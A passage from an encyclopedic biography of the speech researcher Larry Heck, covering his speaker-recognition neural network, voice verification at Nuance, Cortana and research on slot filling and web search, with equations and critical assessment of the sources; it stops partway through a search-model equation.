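# Larry Heck: a career in speech technology and AI assistants

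## Who is Larry Heck, and how did he come to speech research?

Larry Heck is an American electrical engineer who works on speech technology and AI assistants. He is a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta, where he earned his doctorate in 1991. He returned there in 2021 after about thirty years in industrial research. During those years he developed software that recognizes people by their voices, ran search and advertising science at Yahoo!, and worked on virtual assistants, which answer questions and carry out tasks requested in ordinary language. By his own account, he co-founded Microsoft's Cortana and led the North American side of Samsung's Bixby.

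Most published accounts of Heck's career come from him or from institutions that employed, recruited or honored him. The dates in the table come from his website and match those on his Georgia Tech faculty profile.

| Years | Organization | Position | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | SRI (Stanford Research Institute) | Senior research engineer | Acoustics, then speaker recognition |
| 1998–2005 | Nuance Communications, a speech software company | Vice president of research and development | Speech recognition, voice authentication, synthetic speech |
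| 2005–2009 | Yahoo! | Vice president of search and advertising sciences | Web search, online advertising |
| 2009–2014 | Microsoft | Chief scientist of speech products, later Distinguished Engineer in Microsoft Research | Cortana |
| 2014–2017 | Google | Principal scientist in Google Research | Dialogue research |
| 2017–2021 | Samsung | Senior vice president; chief executive of Viv Labs, a company that the inventors of Apple's Siri had founded | Bixby |
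| Since 2021 | Georgia Tech | Professor of electrical and computer engineering and of interactive computing | AI assistants |

Other biographies differ on two of these dates. *Larry Heck, Ph.D*, a profile by the Georgia Research Alliance, which helps Georgia universities recruit scientists, gives 1991 as the year he joined SRI. But the Alliance's *Larry Heck Appointed as Georgia Tech's Rhesa "Ray" S. Farmer Chair* (2021) and Texas Tech University's *Distinguished Engineer Citations* both give 1992, so that is the safer date. Some accounts also put the end of his time at Yahoo! in 2008. Heck told Georgia Tech's engineering magazine in 2024 that in early 2009 Satya Nadella, later Microsoft's chief executive, gave him the job of writing the long-range plan for Microsoft's search engine. If he remembers the date correctly, he was at Yahoo! for at most a small part of 2009.

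### Words, voices and assistants

Speech recognition means working out which words someone spoke, while speaker recognition means working out who spoke them. Speaker verification means checking whether speakers are who they claim to be. For example, when a caller gives an account number, the program compares the caller's voice with one that the account holder registered earlier.

Speech recognizers and speaker recognizers start from the same signal, but information that helps one interferes with the other. If two customers say "transfer fifty dollars", a speech recognizer should return the same text for both, so it has to ignore the differences in pitch, accent and vocal tract that a speaker recognizer depends on.

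Heck used neural networks for speaker recognition in the 1990s, and much of his later work on language relies on them too. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a connection weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In a speaker recognizer, the first layer might receive measurements of a fraction of a second of sound, and the last might have one unit for each known speaker. A program sets the weights during training. It runs many labeled examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The layers between input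 and output are called hidden layers, and deep learning means training networks that have several of them. The curve f has to bend somewhere, because if it were a straight line, ten layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can.

Speech recognition is only the first stage of a voice assistant. Suppose someone says, "Find me a flight from Atlanta to Boston on Friday." The recognizer turns the sound into text. A language-understanding program then identifies the request as a flight search and picks out the details the search requires. Engineers call these details slots, and labeling the words that belong in them is called slot filling. Georgia Tech (2021), in a notice about one of Heck's later papers, gives departure city, arrival city and date as examples of slots. Next, a dialogue manager keeps track of the conversation and chooses the next step, such as running the search or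 asking what time of day would suit. Finally, the assistant composes a reply, and a text-to-speech program speaks it.

An error at one stage affects the stages after it. If recognition, understanding and dialogue management each handled 90 percent of requests correctly, and their errors were independent, the assistant would get only about 73 percent right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Newer assistants often handle several stages with a single large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. For most of Heck's time in industry, though, the stages were separate programs, and the assistant was useful only if they all worked well.

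### From digital filters to a voice-activated calculator

In the interview with Georgia Tech's magazine, Heck says he was drawn to engineering by NASA's space shuttle program rather than by speech. He followed the program as a high-school student in the 1980s. The parts that interested him were signal processing, machine learning and communications, and electrical engineering seemed the best fit for all three.

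Heck's route into speech research began with a year-long project of his own choosing in his senior year at Texas Tech University. Texas Instruments had recently released the TMS32010, a digital signal processor, which is a chip designed to do the repeated multiplications and additions of signal processing at high speed. Heck and his lab partner built a plug-in card that let a personal computer use the chip, making the connections by winding wire around the pins. He spent the rest of the semester programming the card.

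By his own description the programs were fairly simple digital filters. A common type of filter replaces each sample of a signal with a weighted sum of that sample and the ones just before it:

y[n] = b₀x[n] + b₁x[n−1] + … + b_M x[n−M]

Here x[n] is the n-th sample going in and y[n] is the n-th coming out. The weights b₀, …, b_M determine which frequencies pass and which fade, so one set removes a hiss and another a hum. A unit in a neural network does the same arithmetic and then applies a nonlinear function, but its weights are learned through training, while an engineer designs the filter's weights. While Heck was writing filters, he also read about other uses for the chip, including speech recognition. Much of what he read was written by Georgia Tech researchers and published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional society in his field. He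 finished his bachelor's degree in 1986 and went to Georgia Tech for graduate study.

He built his first speech recognizer there in 1987, for a class. Speech recognition had improved sharply in the middle of the decade thanks to a statistical method, the hidden Markov model, and Heck wanted to learn it. He told the Georgia Research Alliance that he made a prototype voice-activated calculator that could answer a spoken problem such as 37 times 256.

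A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of measurements as the visible trace of a process that moves through states nobody can observe directly. For a spoken word, the states correspond roughly to successive portions of its sound, and the measurements describe short slices of the recording. The model consists of three sets of probabilities:

- π(i), the chance that the process starts in state i;
- a(i, j), the chance that it moves from state i to state j at the next step;
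- b(j, x), the chance that state j produces the measurement x.

For a recording x₁, …, x_T and one particular path through the states, s₁, …, s_T, the joint probability is a product:

π(s₁) · b(s₁, x₁) · a(s₁, s₂) · b(s₂, x₂) · … · a(s_{T−1}, s_T) · b(s_T, x_T)

Adding this up over every possible path gives the probability that the model would produce the recording. A simple recognizer of isolated words has one model for each word in its vocabulary. It computes this probability for every model and picks the word whose model scores highest. Because the process can stay in a state for several steps, the same model fits both a slow "seven" and a quick one. This tolerance for differences in timing is a large part of why the method suited speech.

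It coped much less well with differences between people. Recognizers of the time had to be trained on one person's voice and worked properly only for that person. Heck recalls that he and his collaborators tried combining recognizers, each trained on a different speaker, so that a new voice would go to the one trained on the most similar voice. This put a crude form of speaker matching inside a speech recognizer, so his student work already involved both problems. He adds that they wrote a paper on it, and that research on "speaker adaptation" took off about two years later. He was recalling this decades afterward, and the interview does not identify the paper, so his account is weak evidence that the group was ahead of the field, though it is better evidence of what he was working on.

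### The thesis: speech methods for machines

Heck received his master's degree in 1989 and his PhD in 1991, according to Georgia Tech's robotics institute. His doctoral adviser was James McClellan, a signal-processing researcher known for the Parks–McClellan algorithm, a standard way of choosing the weights of a digital filter. Heck's thesis, whose title begins *A Subspace Approach to the Automatic Design of Pattern Recognition Systems*, explored whether speech-processing algorithms would work on the sounds and vibrations of machinery.

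The Georgia Research Alliance's profile explains the idea with a metal-cutting tool. A person can hear when the tool is about to wear out, and the question was whether a machine could do the same. The problem resembles speech recognition because in both cases a hidden condition shapes a sound that a sensor can pick up. Nobody can see the cutting edge properly while it is buried in metal, just as nobody can see the states behind a spoken word. Wear also goes in only one direction, since a worn tool does not become sharp again by itself. A hidden Markov model can represent this by using its states for degrees of wear and setting the probability of moving back toward "sharp" to zero. Heck and McClellan published a short paper on the approach, *Mechanical system monitoring using hidden Markov models*, at the IEEE's 1991 conference on acoustics, speech and signal processing.

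The "subspace" of the thesis title addresses a different difficulty, which is what to measure. A moment of vibration can yield dozens or hundreds of numbers, for instance the energy in each of many frequency bands. Think of them as a point x in a space with d dimensions. A subspace is a smaller flat space inside it, with k dimensions, and projecting the point onto it replaces d numbers with k:

y = Uᵀx

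where the columns of U are the k directions that the designer has decided to keep. With fewer numbers, a program needs fewer examples to learn the difference between a sound tool and a worn one. The danger is in the choice of directions. If the evidence of wear lies in one that the projection throws away, no later stage can recover it.

Engineers already knew a good deal about which properties of speech sounds matter, but they had much less to go on with an unfamiliar drill or pump. This is presumably why "automatic design" is in the title. A procedure that finds the useful directions from recorded examples could be moved from one machine to another without an expert starting over each time. Heck's team later also let data shape the measurements in the neural network it built for recognizing speakers.

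Later work by others supports the premise that a tool's condition is audible. *Hidden Markov models for monitoring machining tool-wear* (Atlas, Ostendorf and Bernard, 2000) reports that acoustic vibrations can be used to estimate wear at the tool's edge remotely, and identifies real-time monitoring of drilling and milling as a use. Nine years after Heck and McClellan's paper, researchers still considered applying hidden Markov models to machine sounds worth developing, though this does not show how well Heck's own system performed.

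The thesis also helps to explain his first job. He started at SRI in acoustics research and only later moved to its Speech Technology and Research Laboratory, where he founded the speaker recognition group. One of his early projects there involved an assistant platform developed by Adam Cheyer, who later co-founded Siri. The platform could alert a user when an email arrived from a particular sender. According to the Georgia Research Alliance's profile, Heck extended this to voicemail with speaker verification, which was needed because a voicemail may identify the caller only by voice. Heck says of the mid-1990s office assistant that "nothing seemed to work". Most of the component technologies, including speech recognition, were still not good enough.

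### Honors

The IEEE made Heck a Fellow in 2016, while he was at Google. Its list of *2016 Newly Elevated Fellows* cites his "leadership in application of machine learning to spoken and text language processing", which covers his work on search as well as speech.

Both of his universities honored him the following year. Texas Tech's engineering college gave him its Distinguished Engineer Award on April 21, 2017, one of five given that day, according to Texas Tech University's *2017 Distinguished Engineers*. Recipients must be distinguished in their profession, inspire their peers and have shown a continuing interest in areas outside engineering. Georgia Tech's College of Engineering inducted him into its Academy of Distinguished Engineering Alumni, which held that year's inductions on April 8. The academy's general standard is contributing to the profession, advancing in one's career and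 enhancing the lives of others (Georgia Tech, 2017).

Heck's most recent major honor is his election as a Fellow of the National Academy of Inventors. The Academy's *2024 Fellows List* (2024) places him in the class of 2024, with induction set for June 26, 2025, in Atlanta. Georgia Tech's *Heck, Xia Elected to National Academy of Inventors* (2024) puts him in a "2025 class", probably because of the ceremony date. The Georgia Research Alliance's profile implies that he was elected before he moved to Georgia Tech in 2021. That cannot be right, because the Academy accepts only nominees with an academic or non-profit research affiliation, and Heck was at Samsung before August 2021.

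The National Academy of Inventors' *2024 Fellows Book* (2025) credits Heck with founding Cortana and with the "first large-scale deployment of deep neural networks (HSN, 2000)", HSN being the Home Shopping Network. The Georgia Research Alliance's appointment notice dates that deployment to 1999 and calls it only one of the earliest. Several other entries in the book use the first person (one scientist's refers to "my greatest accomplishment"), which suggests that the Academy printed text the fellows had supplied. If so, the entry is Heck's own description of his achievement, and its publication by the Academy adds little evidence that the deployment was the first.

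According to Heck's website, he holds more than 50 United States patents, but Georgia Tech's *2024 Class of National Academy of Inventors (NAI) Fellows* (2024), a notice from the university's licensing office, includes applications as well as granted patents in its count of "more than 50."

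## What did his neural network for recognizing speakers do at SRI and Nuance?

The speaker recognition group that Heck founded at SRI worked on telephone speech. Most handsets of the 1990s had either a carbon-button microphone, in which sound compresses carbon granules and changes their electrical resistance, or an electret microphone, which has a thin membrane with a permanent electric charge. The two distort a voice in different ways, so a program can fail to recognize a speaker who switches telephones.

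Handset mismatch occurs when a customer enrolls on one type of handset and later calls from another. Heck, Konig and colleagues (2000) reported in *Robustness to telephone handset distortion in speaker recognition by discriminative feature design* that it increased errors up to tenfold, even after standard corrections. In a Speech Technology interview from about 2003, *Larry Heck, Vice President of R&D, Nuance Communications*, Heck put the increase at 10 to 20 times.

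Verification programs of the period compared each call with two statistical models, one of the claimed speaker and one of people in general, known as the background model. Both were usually Gaussian mixture models, which describe the spread of a set of measurements as a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves. For T short slices of speech, x₁, …, x_T, the score was an average difference of log-probabilities:

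S = (1/T) Σ [log p(x_t | speaker) − log p(x_t | background)]

The program accepted the caller if S was above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more customers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally frequent, and a lower rate is better.

Heck's first remedy changed the background model. In *Handset-Dependent Background Models for Robust Text-Independent Speaker Recognition*, Heck and Weintraub (1997) found that errors depended mainly on changes in handset type, not changes in telephone line. They therefore compared each customer with a background model trained on the type of handset the customer had enrolled with. The microphone then affects both terms of the score similarly, and much of its effect cancels. With the threshold set to reject 10 percent of genuine speakers, the new models cut false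 acceptances by more than 60 percent.

The remedy corrected the score but not the distorted measurements. In *Robust Text-Independent Speaker Identification over Telephone Channels* (1999), Murthy, Beaufays, Heck and colleagues looked for measurements that vary less from one telephone to another. The neural network was an attempt to learn such measurements from examples.

### The network, layer by layer

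Heck built the network with Yochai Konig, Mitch Weintraub and Kemal Sonmez. They first described it in 1998, with Konig as lead author, and Heck led the longer journal paper of 2000.

The network's input came from ordinary speech processing. Every 10 milliseconds, a program took a 25-millisecond slice of sound, called a frame, and measured its energy in 24 frequency bands. It converted the logarithms of those energies into 17 cepstral coefficients, which describe the overall shape of the spectrum, and then subtracted each coefficient's average over the recording. A fixed filter multiplies the spectrum, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so this subtraction removes the filter's effect. Subtraction cannot remove nonlinear distortion, which changes with the sound.

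The team added an estimate of pitch to the 17 coefficients. The network received the current frame and the four frames before and after it, which makes 9 × 18 = 162 numbers covering about a tenth of a second.

| Layer | Units | Weights coming in | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 162 | – | Kept |
| First hidden layer | 500 | 81,000 | Kept |
| Bottleneck | 34 | 17,000 | Kept |
| Third hidden layer | 500 | 17,000 | Discarded |
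| Output | 31 | 15,500 | Discarded |

The 31 outputs stood for the 31 people in the training recordings, about two hours of telephone conversation. Each output was the network's estimate of the probability that a particular person was speaking. Training reduced a standard measure of error, the cross-entropy:

J = −E Σᵢ [dᵢ log Yᵢ + (1 − dᵢ) log(1 − Yᵢ)]

Here Yᵢ is the network's probability for speaker i, dᵢ is 1 for the actual speaker and 0 for everyone else, and E is the average over the training data. J is large when the network gives the actual speaker a low probability or someone else a high one.

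The choice of recordings mattered as much as the formula, because the same people spoke over several telephones. To do well, the network had to rely on properties of a voice that carried over from one handset to another. Unlike many earlier methods, this one did not require "stereo" recordings, which capture the same speech through two microphones at once.

The network could only choose among the 31 speakers it was trained on, which would not help a bank identify its customers, so the team removed the last two layers after training. The remaining layers turned 162 numbers into the 34 values of the bottleneck, a narrow hidden layer that forces the network to compress its input. Those 34 values replaced the usual measurements in a Gaussian mixture system, which could enroll new speakers without retraining the network. Konig, Heck and colleagues state in *Nonlinear Discriminant Feature Extraction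 for Robust Text-Independent Speaker Recognition* that this step assumes features that separate the training speakers will also separate other people.

Networks with this many layers were hard to train. The units in the two large hidden layers pass their sums through an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If the sums start out on the flat parts, changing a weight has almost no effect on the output, and training stalls. The corrections also tend to shrink as the program works backward from the output layer. Heck's team took a solution from a 1996 Stanford thesis by Michael Lehr, which was to draw each starting weight evenly at random from the range

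−c√(3/N) to +c√(3/N)

where N is the number of inputs to the layer and c is a constant between 1 and 1.5. For the first hidden layer N is 162 and √(3/162) is about 0.136, so the weights start within ±0.136 if c is 1 and within ±0.204 if c is 1.5. Numbers drawn evenly from this range have a variance of c²/N. If the inputs are independent and of roughly unit size, a sum of N weighted inputs has a variance of about N × c²/N = c². The typical sum is therefore the same size however many inputs a layer has, and most sums start on the sloping part of the curve.

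Konig and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. On speech it had not trained on, the full network picked the right speaker for 28.9 percent of frames, where guessing would get about 3 percent. Accuracy fell to 25.9 percent without pitch and to 18.6 percent with one frame of input instead of nine. But a simpler network with one hidden layer did better, at 37.2 percent. Widening the full network's bottleneck to 50 units barely helped, so they blamed a shortage of data. They wanted at least ten frames for every adjustable number in the network and had fewer than five. The simpler network's hidden layer had 500 units, though, so it had no short list of values to pass on.

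### How much it reduced errors

The team tested the network on recordings from the speaker recognition evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gave research groups a common set of test calls.

On the 1997 recordings, the network's new features used alone did worse than the standard ones in seven of the eight comparisons that Konig and colleagues published. For men's voices in 30-second tests, for example, the equal error rate was 11.0 percent with the network and 7.9 percent with the standard system. But a weighted average of the two systems' scores, usually 70 percent standard and 30 percent network, beat the standard system in all eight comparisons, and its error rate in that example was 7.1 percent. The two systems' scores were only partly correlated, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

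Konig and colleagues reported that combining the systems gave an average improvement of about 15 percent over 12 tests. In the eight results they printed, the average reduction in equal error rate was smaller, at about 10 percent, with a range of 3 to 16 percent.

The network did better on the 1998 recordings, which came from 500 speakers. These are the equal error rates, in percent, for 30-second tests after two minutes of training speech from a single conversation:

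| System | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Standard features | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| Network features | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Standard features with score normalization | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| Network combined with the normalized standard system | 11.4 | 10.8 |

Douglas Reynolds had published a rival remedy, score normalization, in 1997. It needs no neural network. The program scores impostors' recordings from each type of handset against a customer's model and records the average score μ and the spread σ for each type. When a call comes in, the program identifies the handset and replaces the score S with (S − μ)/σ. Heck and colleagues report equal error rates for 18 combinations of sex, amount of training speech and test length. The normalized standard system beat the network alone in all 18, though the comparison is a little unfair because the network's scores were not normalized. The combined system was the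 best in all 18. Heck and colleagues put its advantage over the normalized standard system at about 15 percent, but the rates they printed show reductions of 7 to 16 percent, averaging about 11.

The improvement of up to 28 percent cited in the abstract is for the network compared with standard features without normalization. It matches the result for men with the most training speech and 30-second tests, where the error rate fell from 16.5 to 11.9 percent. In the same test, normalization alone lowered it to 11.6 percent.

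The network helped most in the conditions its designers had intended it for. The next table gives equal error rates by handset for men and women combined, again with 30-second tests and one training conversation.

| Enrolled on | Tested on | Standard | Network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electret | Electret | 11.6 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Carbon-button | Carbon-button | 24.7 | 17.9 | 17.4 |
| Electret | Carbon-button | 33.9 | 23.0 | 21.2 |
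| Carbon-button | Electret | 26.2 | 19.6 | 14.4 |

The network alone cut errors by about a third for people who enrolled on an electret handset and called from a carbon-button one, but it increased errors when both calls came from electret handsets. It also did slightly worse than standard features in most of the 3-second tests, and Heck and colleagues advised against using it alone on such short recordings.

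### Was it the first large deep network in speech?

Some accounts credit Heck's SRI team with the first successful large-scale deep learning in speech processing. The network had three hidden layers, so "deep learning" is a fair description, but the team did not use the term in 2000. The journal abstract of *Robustness to Telephone Handset Distortion in Speaker Recognition by Discriminative Feature Design* began "A method is described". Microsoft's later web page for the paper has almost the same abstract but begins "A deep neural network (deep learning) method is described". The new wording is accurate, but it could give the impression that the team described its work that way at the time.

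The description "large-scale" is harder to defend. The layer sizes imply about 130,000 weights, and Konig and colleagues give a round figure of 150,000 adjustable numbers. The training data came from 31 people, and the team considered two hours of speech too little.

"First" is doubtful too, at least for speech processing as a whole. Both papers cite earlier neural networks that learned features for speech recognition. Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues trained a network jointly with a hidden Markov model in 1992. In 1997 Fontaine, Ris and Boite used a network with two hidden layers for the same kind of feature extraction, in a large-vocabulary recognizer of isolated words. Konig and Weintraub had themselves tried the technique on speech recognition at SRI by 1996. Heck's team extended it to speaker recognition and aimed it at the handset problem. The papers support the narrower claim that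 this was an early use of a deep network for recognizing speakers.

Another claim is that the network won NIST's 1998 evaluation. Its source is an overview of that evaluation, *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, by Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues (2000). But according to their abstract, they present the overall results "without identification of specific systems", so the paper is weak support for a claim about who won. Heck and colleagues do not mention a win either, and compare the network only with systems they ran themselves. SRI may have come first, but if so, the network's own results suggest that it won as part of a combination.

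### Nuance and the Home Shopping Network

In 1998 Heck moved to Nuance, which SRI had spun off to commercialize its speech recognition software. Nuance developed its voice authentication software that year, according to the trade publication destinationCRM, and sold it as Nuance Verifier. A customer enrolled by speaking for about 15 seconds, and the program stored a "voiceprint" to compare with later calls.

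The product's best-known early customer was the Home Shopping Network, a television retailer that received about 200,000 calls a day. Nuance Communications' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2000), the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes the system, which the two companies began working on together in July 1999. Callers said their telephone number, and one program recognized the digits while Verifier used the same words to check the voice. The retailer had previously asked callers for a customer number, and many who could not remember it pressed zero to reach an operator. Voiceprints also let the retailer track purchases by person instead of by household.

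The prospectus supports 1999 as the date of the deployment, while the National Academy of Inventors' book gives 2000. A Nuance manager, Brett Beranek, later said in Biometric Update's *Nuance voice biometrics solution hits milestone* that the company's first commercial deployment of voice biometrics was in 2001. The prospectus is the better evidence because Nuance filed it with regulators in March 2000.

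In *Speech Recognition Blasts into Future* (Montalbano, 2000), Nuance's marketing vice president, Steve Ehrlich, describes the Home Shopping Network deployment as the first large-scale use of voiceprints. His description does not support the broader claim in the Academy's book that it was the first large-scale deployment of deep neural networks. That claim can be true only if Verifier contained such a network.

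The evidence that Nuance used the network in a product is circumstantial. Heck joined Nuance just after developing it, and the trained part was fast enough to process speech in less than 0.4 times the speech's duration. Heck and colleagues called the approach "feasible in realistic settings". But when they revised their paper in September 1999, two months after the Home Shopping Network project began, they did not mention any product that used the network. A spoken telephone number also lasts only a few seconds, and the network did poorly by itself on speech of about that length.

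Nuance's prospectus calls a voiceprint "a statistical model of the caller's voice" and says unnamed "proprietary techniques" handle differences between telephones. Its account of the technology does not mention neural networks. Verifier could still have used the SRI network, which also fed its output to a statistical model, but the public evidence does not establish that it did.

Nuance did publish a different remedy for handset mismatch, in which the voiceprint improves with use. Heck and Mirghafori (2000), in *On-Line Unsupervised Adaptation in Speaker Verification*, start with a customer who enrolls on handset type A and later calls from type B. The program detects the new handset and builds a temporary model for it. It does this by applying the known differences between the background models for A and B to the customer's own model. The center μ of each bell curve, for instance, becomes

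μ + (μ_B − μ_A)

If the caller's score S is above the acceptance threshold θ, the program adds the new speech to the customer's model, with a weight that depends on how convincing the match was:

W = 1 − exp(−(S − θ)² / 2r²)

The constant r sets how quickly the weight rises. If r is 1, a caller who barely passes gets a weight near 0, one who passes by one point gets 0.39, and one who passes by two points gets 0.86, so an impostor who barely passes does little damage to the voiceprint. Finally, the program converts the new information back to handset type A before storing it, so that every call updates a single model of fixed size.

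Heck and Mirghafori tested this on recordings of Japanese digits. After eight further calls, one of them from an impostor, the equal error rate fell from 5.67 to 2.21 percent. When the genuine calls were labeled for the program, the rate fell to 0.91 percent. The test used 5,222 voice models, but they came from only 40 people, so the voices varied far less than those of a retailer's customers would.

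Heck told Speech Technology that SRI and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had partly overcome handset mismatch in the mid-1990s. He said Nuance's automatic learning had "essentially mitigated" what remained, and did not mention the neural network.

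## What did he build at Yahoo!, Microsoft, Google and Samsung?

Heck's interest in assistants goes back to SRI, where he worked on an office assistant. The Georgia Research Alliance traces that idea to his talks with Adam Cheyer. According to Microsoft Research's *Anticipating More from Cortana*, a 2014 article based on an interview with Heck, he also belonged to an SRI team that laid the groundwork for CALO, a military-funded project to build assistants that learn from experience. CALO began in 2003, five years after Heck left SRI.

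Heck joined Yahoo! in 2005 and worked on search and advertising instead of speech. According to the Georgia Research Alliance, his team handled the science behind Yahoo!'s web search, ads sold beside search results, ads matched to the text of a web page, and display ads. He also co-founded Yahoo! Labs, which combined his group with the company's existing research division.

This experience mattered for assistants because a search engine gets constant feedback from its users. If many people type the same query, skip the first two results and click the third, their clicks are evidence of what the query means, and nobody has to label examples by hand. Engineers can write rules for common requests such as weather and alarms, but not for the millions of rare ones. *Beyond voice recognition* (Stolcke, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues), the summary of a talk that Heck helped give, describes using click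 data from web search to extend Cortana from common requests to rare ones.

### How Cortana began

Heck has given two accounts of Cortana's origin. In the 2024 interview with Georgia Tech, he begins in early 2009, when Satya Nadella asked him to write a long-range plan for Microsoft's search engine. One section of the plan was titled "Conversational Search." Bill Gates had recently written about the same subject during one of his "Think Weeks", and Nadella encouraged Heck to contact him. Heck says this led to him becoming chief scientist of Microsoft's speech team and starting "Project Louise", which became Cortana.

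In the 2014 account, Heck was working for Nadella on a plan for virtual assistants when Zig Serafin invited him to join the speech team. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, had chosen Serafin to unify the company's speech projects. Heck and Serafin then planned the assistant together.

The two accounts are compatible but divide the credit differently. Heck left Gates and Project Louise out of the 2014 account and Serafin out of the 2024 one. The 2014 account is probably more reliable about who did what, because he gave it only five years after the events and Microsoft published it while many of the people involved still worked there.

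The early team included the researchers Dilek Hakkani-Tür, Gokhan Tur and Andreas Stolcke, the software developer Madhu Chinthakunta and the designer Lisa Stifelman. They built prototypes, and Heck's group hired and trained engineers with doctorates to develop the work in the product team. Heck and his colleagues then moved to Microsoft Research to work on later generations of the technology. Near the end of the project, Geoff Zweig led user studies of the prototype there. Heck credited the underlying vision to Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who had worked on conversational systems since the early 1990s.

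The Georgia Research Alliance and the National Academy of Inventors both credit Heck with founding Cortana. In *Larry P. Heck*, the biography on his website, he calls himself "a co-founder". This fits the evidence better, because Microsoft says he and Serafin set the vision and the long-range plan together.

### Cortana's release and withdrawal

Microsoft released Cortana in April 2014 on Windows Phone 8.1 and meant it to anticipate requests as well as answer them. If a user asked for the temperature every afternoon before leaving work, Cortana would learn to offer it unprompted. With permission to read the user's calendar and email, it could also warn that a rescheduled meeting clashed with another appointment.

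Heck told Microsoft Research that assistants were then at the stage web search was at in the mid-1990s. People found websites through the Yahoo! directory, which organized them into categories, until the web outgrew it and search engines replaced it. He expected assistants to broaden in the same way, from reminders and calendars to any information or transaction. He said Microsoft had designed Cortana to expand into all these areas.

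Microsoft brought Cortana to Windows 10, Android and iPhones in 2015 and to a smart speaker in 2017. But by January 2019 Nadella no longer saw it as a direct competitor to Alexa and Siri. Microsoft shut down the phone apps in March 2021 and the Windows app in August 2023, and removed the last Cortana features from its Outlook mobile app in 2024. It directed Windows users to Copilot, a chatbot built on large language models.

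Heck was right that assistants would handle a wider range of subjects, but wrong about Cortana's part in it. They did so mainly because one model could be trained on an enormous range of text, which made it less important to build support for each subject separately.

### Labeling the words of a request

While Cortana was in development, Heck co-authored research on a problem every such assistant had to solve, which was finding the details in a request. Mesnil, Dauphin and colleagues (2015), in *Using Recurrent Neural Networks for Slot Filling in Spoken Language Understanding*, treated this as a matter of giving every word one label. A word can begin a slot, continue a slot that an earlier word began, or lie outside all slots. A flight request would look like this:

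| Word | Label |
|---|---|
| Show | Outside |
| flights | Outside |
| from | Outside |
| Boston | Begins departure city |
| to | Outside |
| New | Begins arrival city |
| York | Continues arrival city |
| on | Outside |
| Friday | Begins date |

The program needs the surrounding words to produce these labels, because Boston could be either the departure or the arrival city. Mesnil and colleagues first turned each word into a list of numbers that the network learned during training, so that words used in similar ways had similar numbers. They then gave the network each word along with its neighbors. With a window of three words, the network labels "Boston" using "from Boston to".

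That window fails at "York", where the network sees only "New York on" and the crucial word "to" is out of view. A recurrent neural network deals with this by carrying information forward from one word to the next. In the type known as an Elman network, the hidden layer at word t is

h_t = f(Ux_t + Vh_{t−1})

where x_t is the numbers for the word and its neighbors, h_{t−1} is the hidden layer at the previous word, U and V are tables of learned weights, and f is an S-shaped curve. The hidden layer at "New" can record that an arrival city has begun, and the network can use that record when it labels "York". A final layer converts h_t into a probability for each possible label. The team also tried Jordan networks, which carry forward the previous word's label probabilities instead of its hidden layer.

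The main test used ATIS, a standard collection of spoken requests for airline information. It had 4,978 requests for training and tuning, 893 for testing, and 128 different labels. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the slots a program reports that are right, with recall R, the share of the real slots that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

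An Elman network scored 96.29 percent when it was also given lists of names, such as airlines and airports. The rival method was the conditional random field, which uses features chosen by engineers and scores the whole sequence of labels together. Mesnil and colleagues report an improvement of about 2 percentage points over it on ATIS. They also tested the programs on the output of a speech recognizer that got 13.8 percent of words wrong. All scores fell significantly, but the recurrent networks stayed ahead.

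Without the neighboring words, the Elman network lost 1.83 points and the Jordan network lost 29. According to the paper's introduction, the best design was a Jordan network that processes the sentence in both directions, but according to its results section, processing in both directions did not help any of the models.

On requests about entertainment, the conditional random field at first beat the recurrent networks, scoring 90.64 percent. The names of films and shows can be long, and every word of a name needs a matching label, which favors a method that scores the whole sequence of labels. The recurrent network reached 91.14 percent only after the team added a search for the best overall sequence and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. The team also trained a recurrent network and a conditional random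 field as a single model, which did particularly well on requests about movies.

Part of the remaining error on ATIS came from mistakes in its labels. When researchers later corrected labels, error rates fell by 19 to 52 percent, depending on the model. Small differences between programs that score around 96 percent are therefore weak evidence of which one understands requests better.

The paper won the IEEE Signal Processing Society's Best Paper Award for 2020, according to Georgia Tech's *Heck Wins IEEE SPS Best Paper Award* (2021). Heck was one of 11 authors, and the first two, Grégoire Mesnil and Yann Dauphin, did part of the work as interns at Microsoft Research.

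### Matching queries with web pages

Heck's other award-winning paper from this period is about search. A search engine that only matches keywords will miss a page that uses different words from the query. *Learning Deep Structured Semantic Models for Web Search using Clickthrough Data* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network trained to turn queries and page titles into lists of 128 numbers that a program can compare directly.

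The first step adds a mark to each end of a word, then splits it into overlapping groups of three characters. "Good" becomes #go, goo, ood and od#. A vocabulary of 500,000 words needs only 30,621 groups, and only 22 of the words have the same set of groups as another word. The method also works for words that never appeared in training, because their groups usually appeared in other words.

The network receives the counts of these groups and passes them through two layers of 300 units to an output layer of 128. Queries and titles go through the same network. If y_Q is the output for a query and y_D the output for a page title, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

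R(Q, D) = (y_Q · y_D) / (‖y_Q‖ ‖y_D‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training relied on clicks. For each query, the program took a page that a user had clicked and four randomly chosen pages that the user had not. It converted the similarities into probabilities,

P(D | Q) = exp(γR(Q, D)) / Σ exp(γR(Q, D′))

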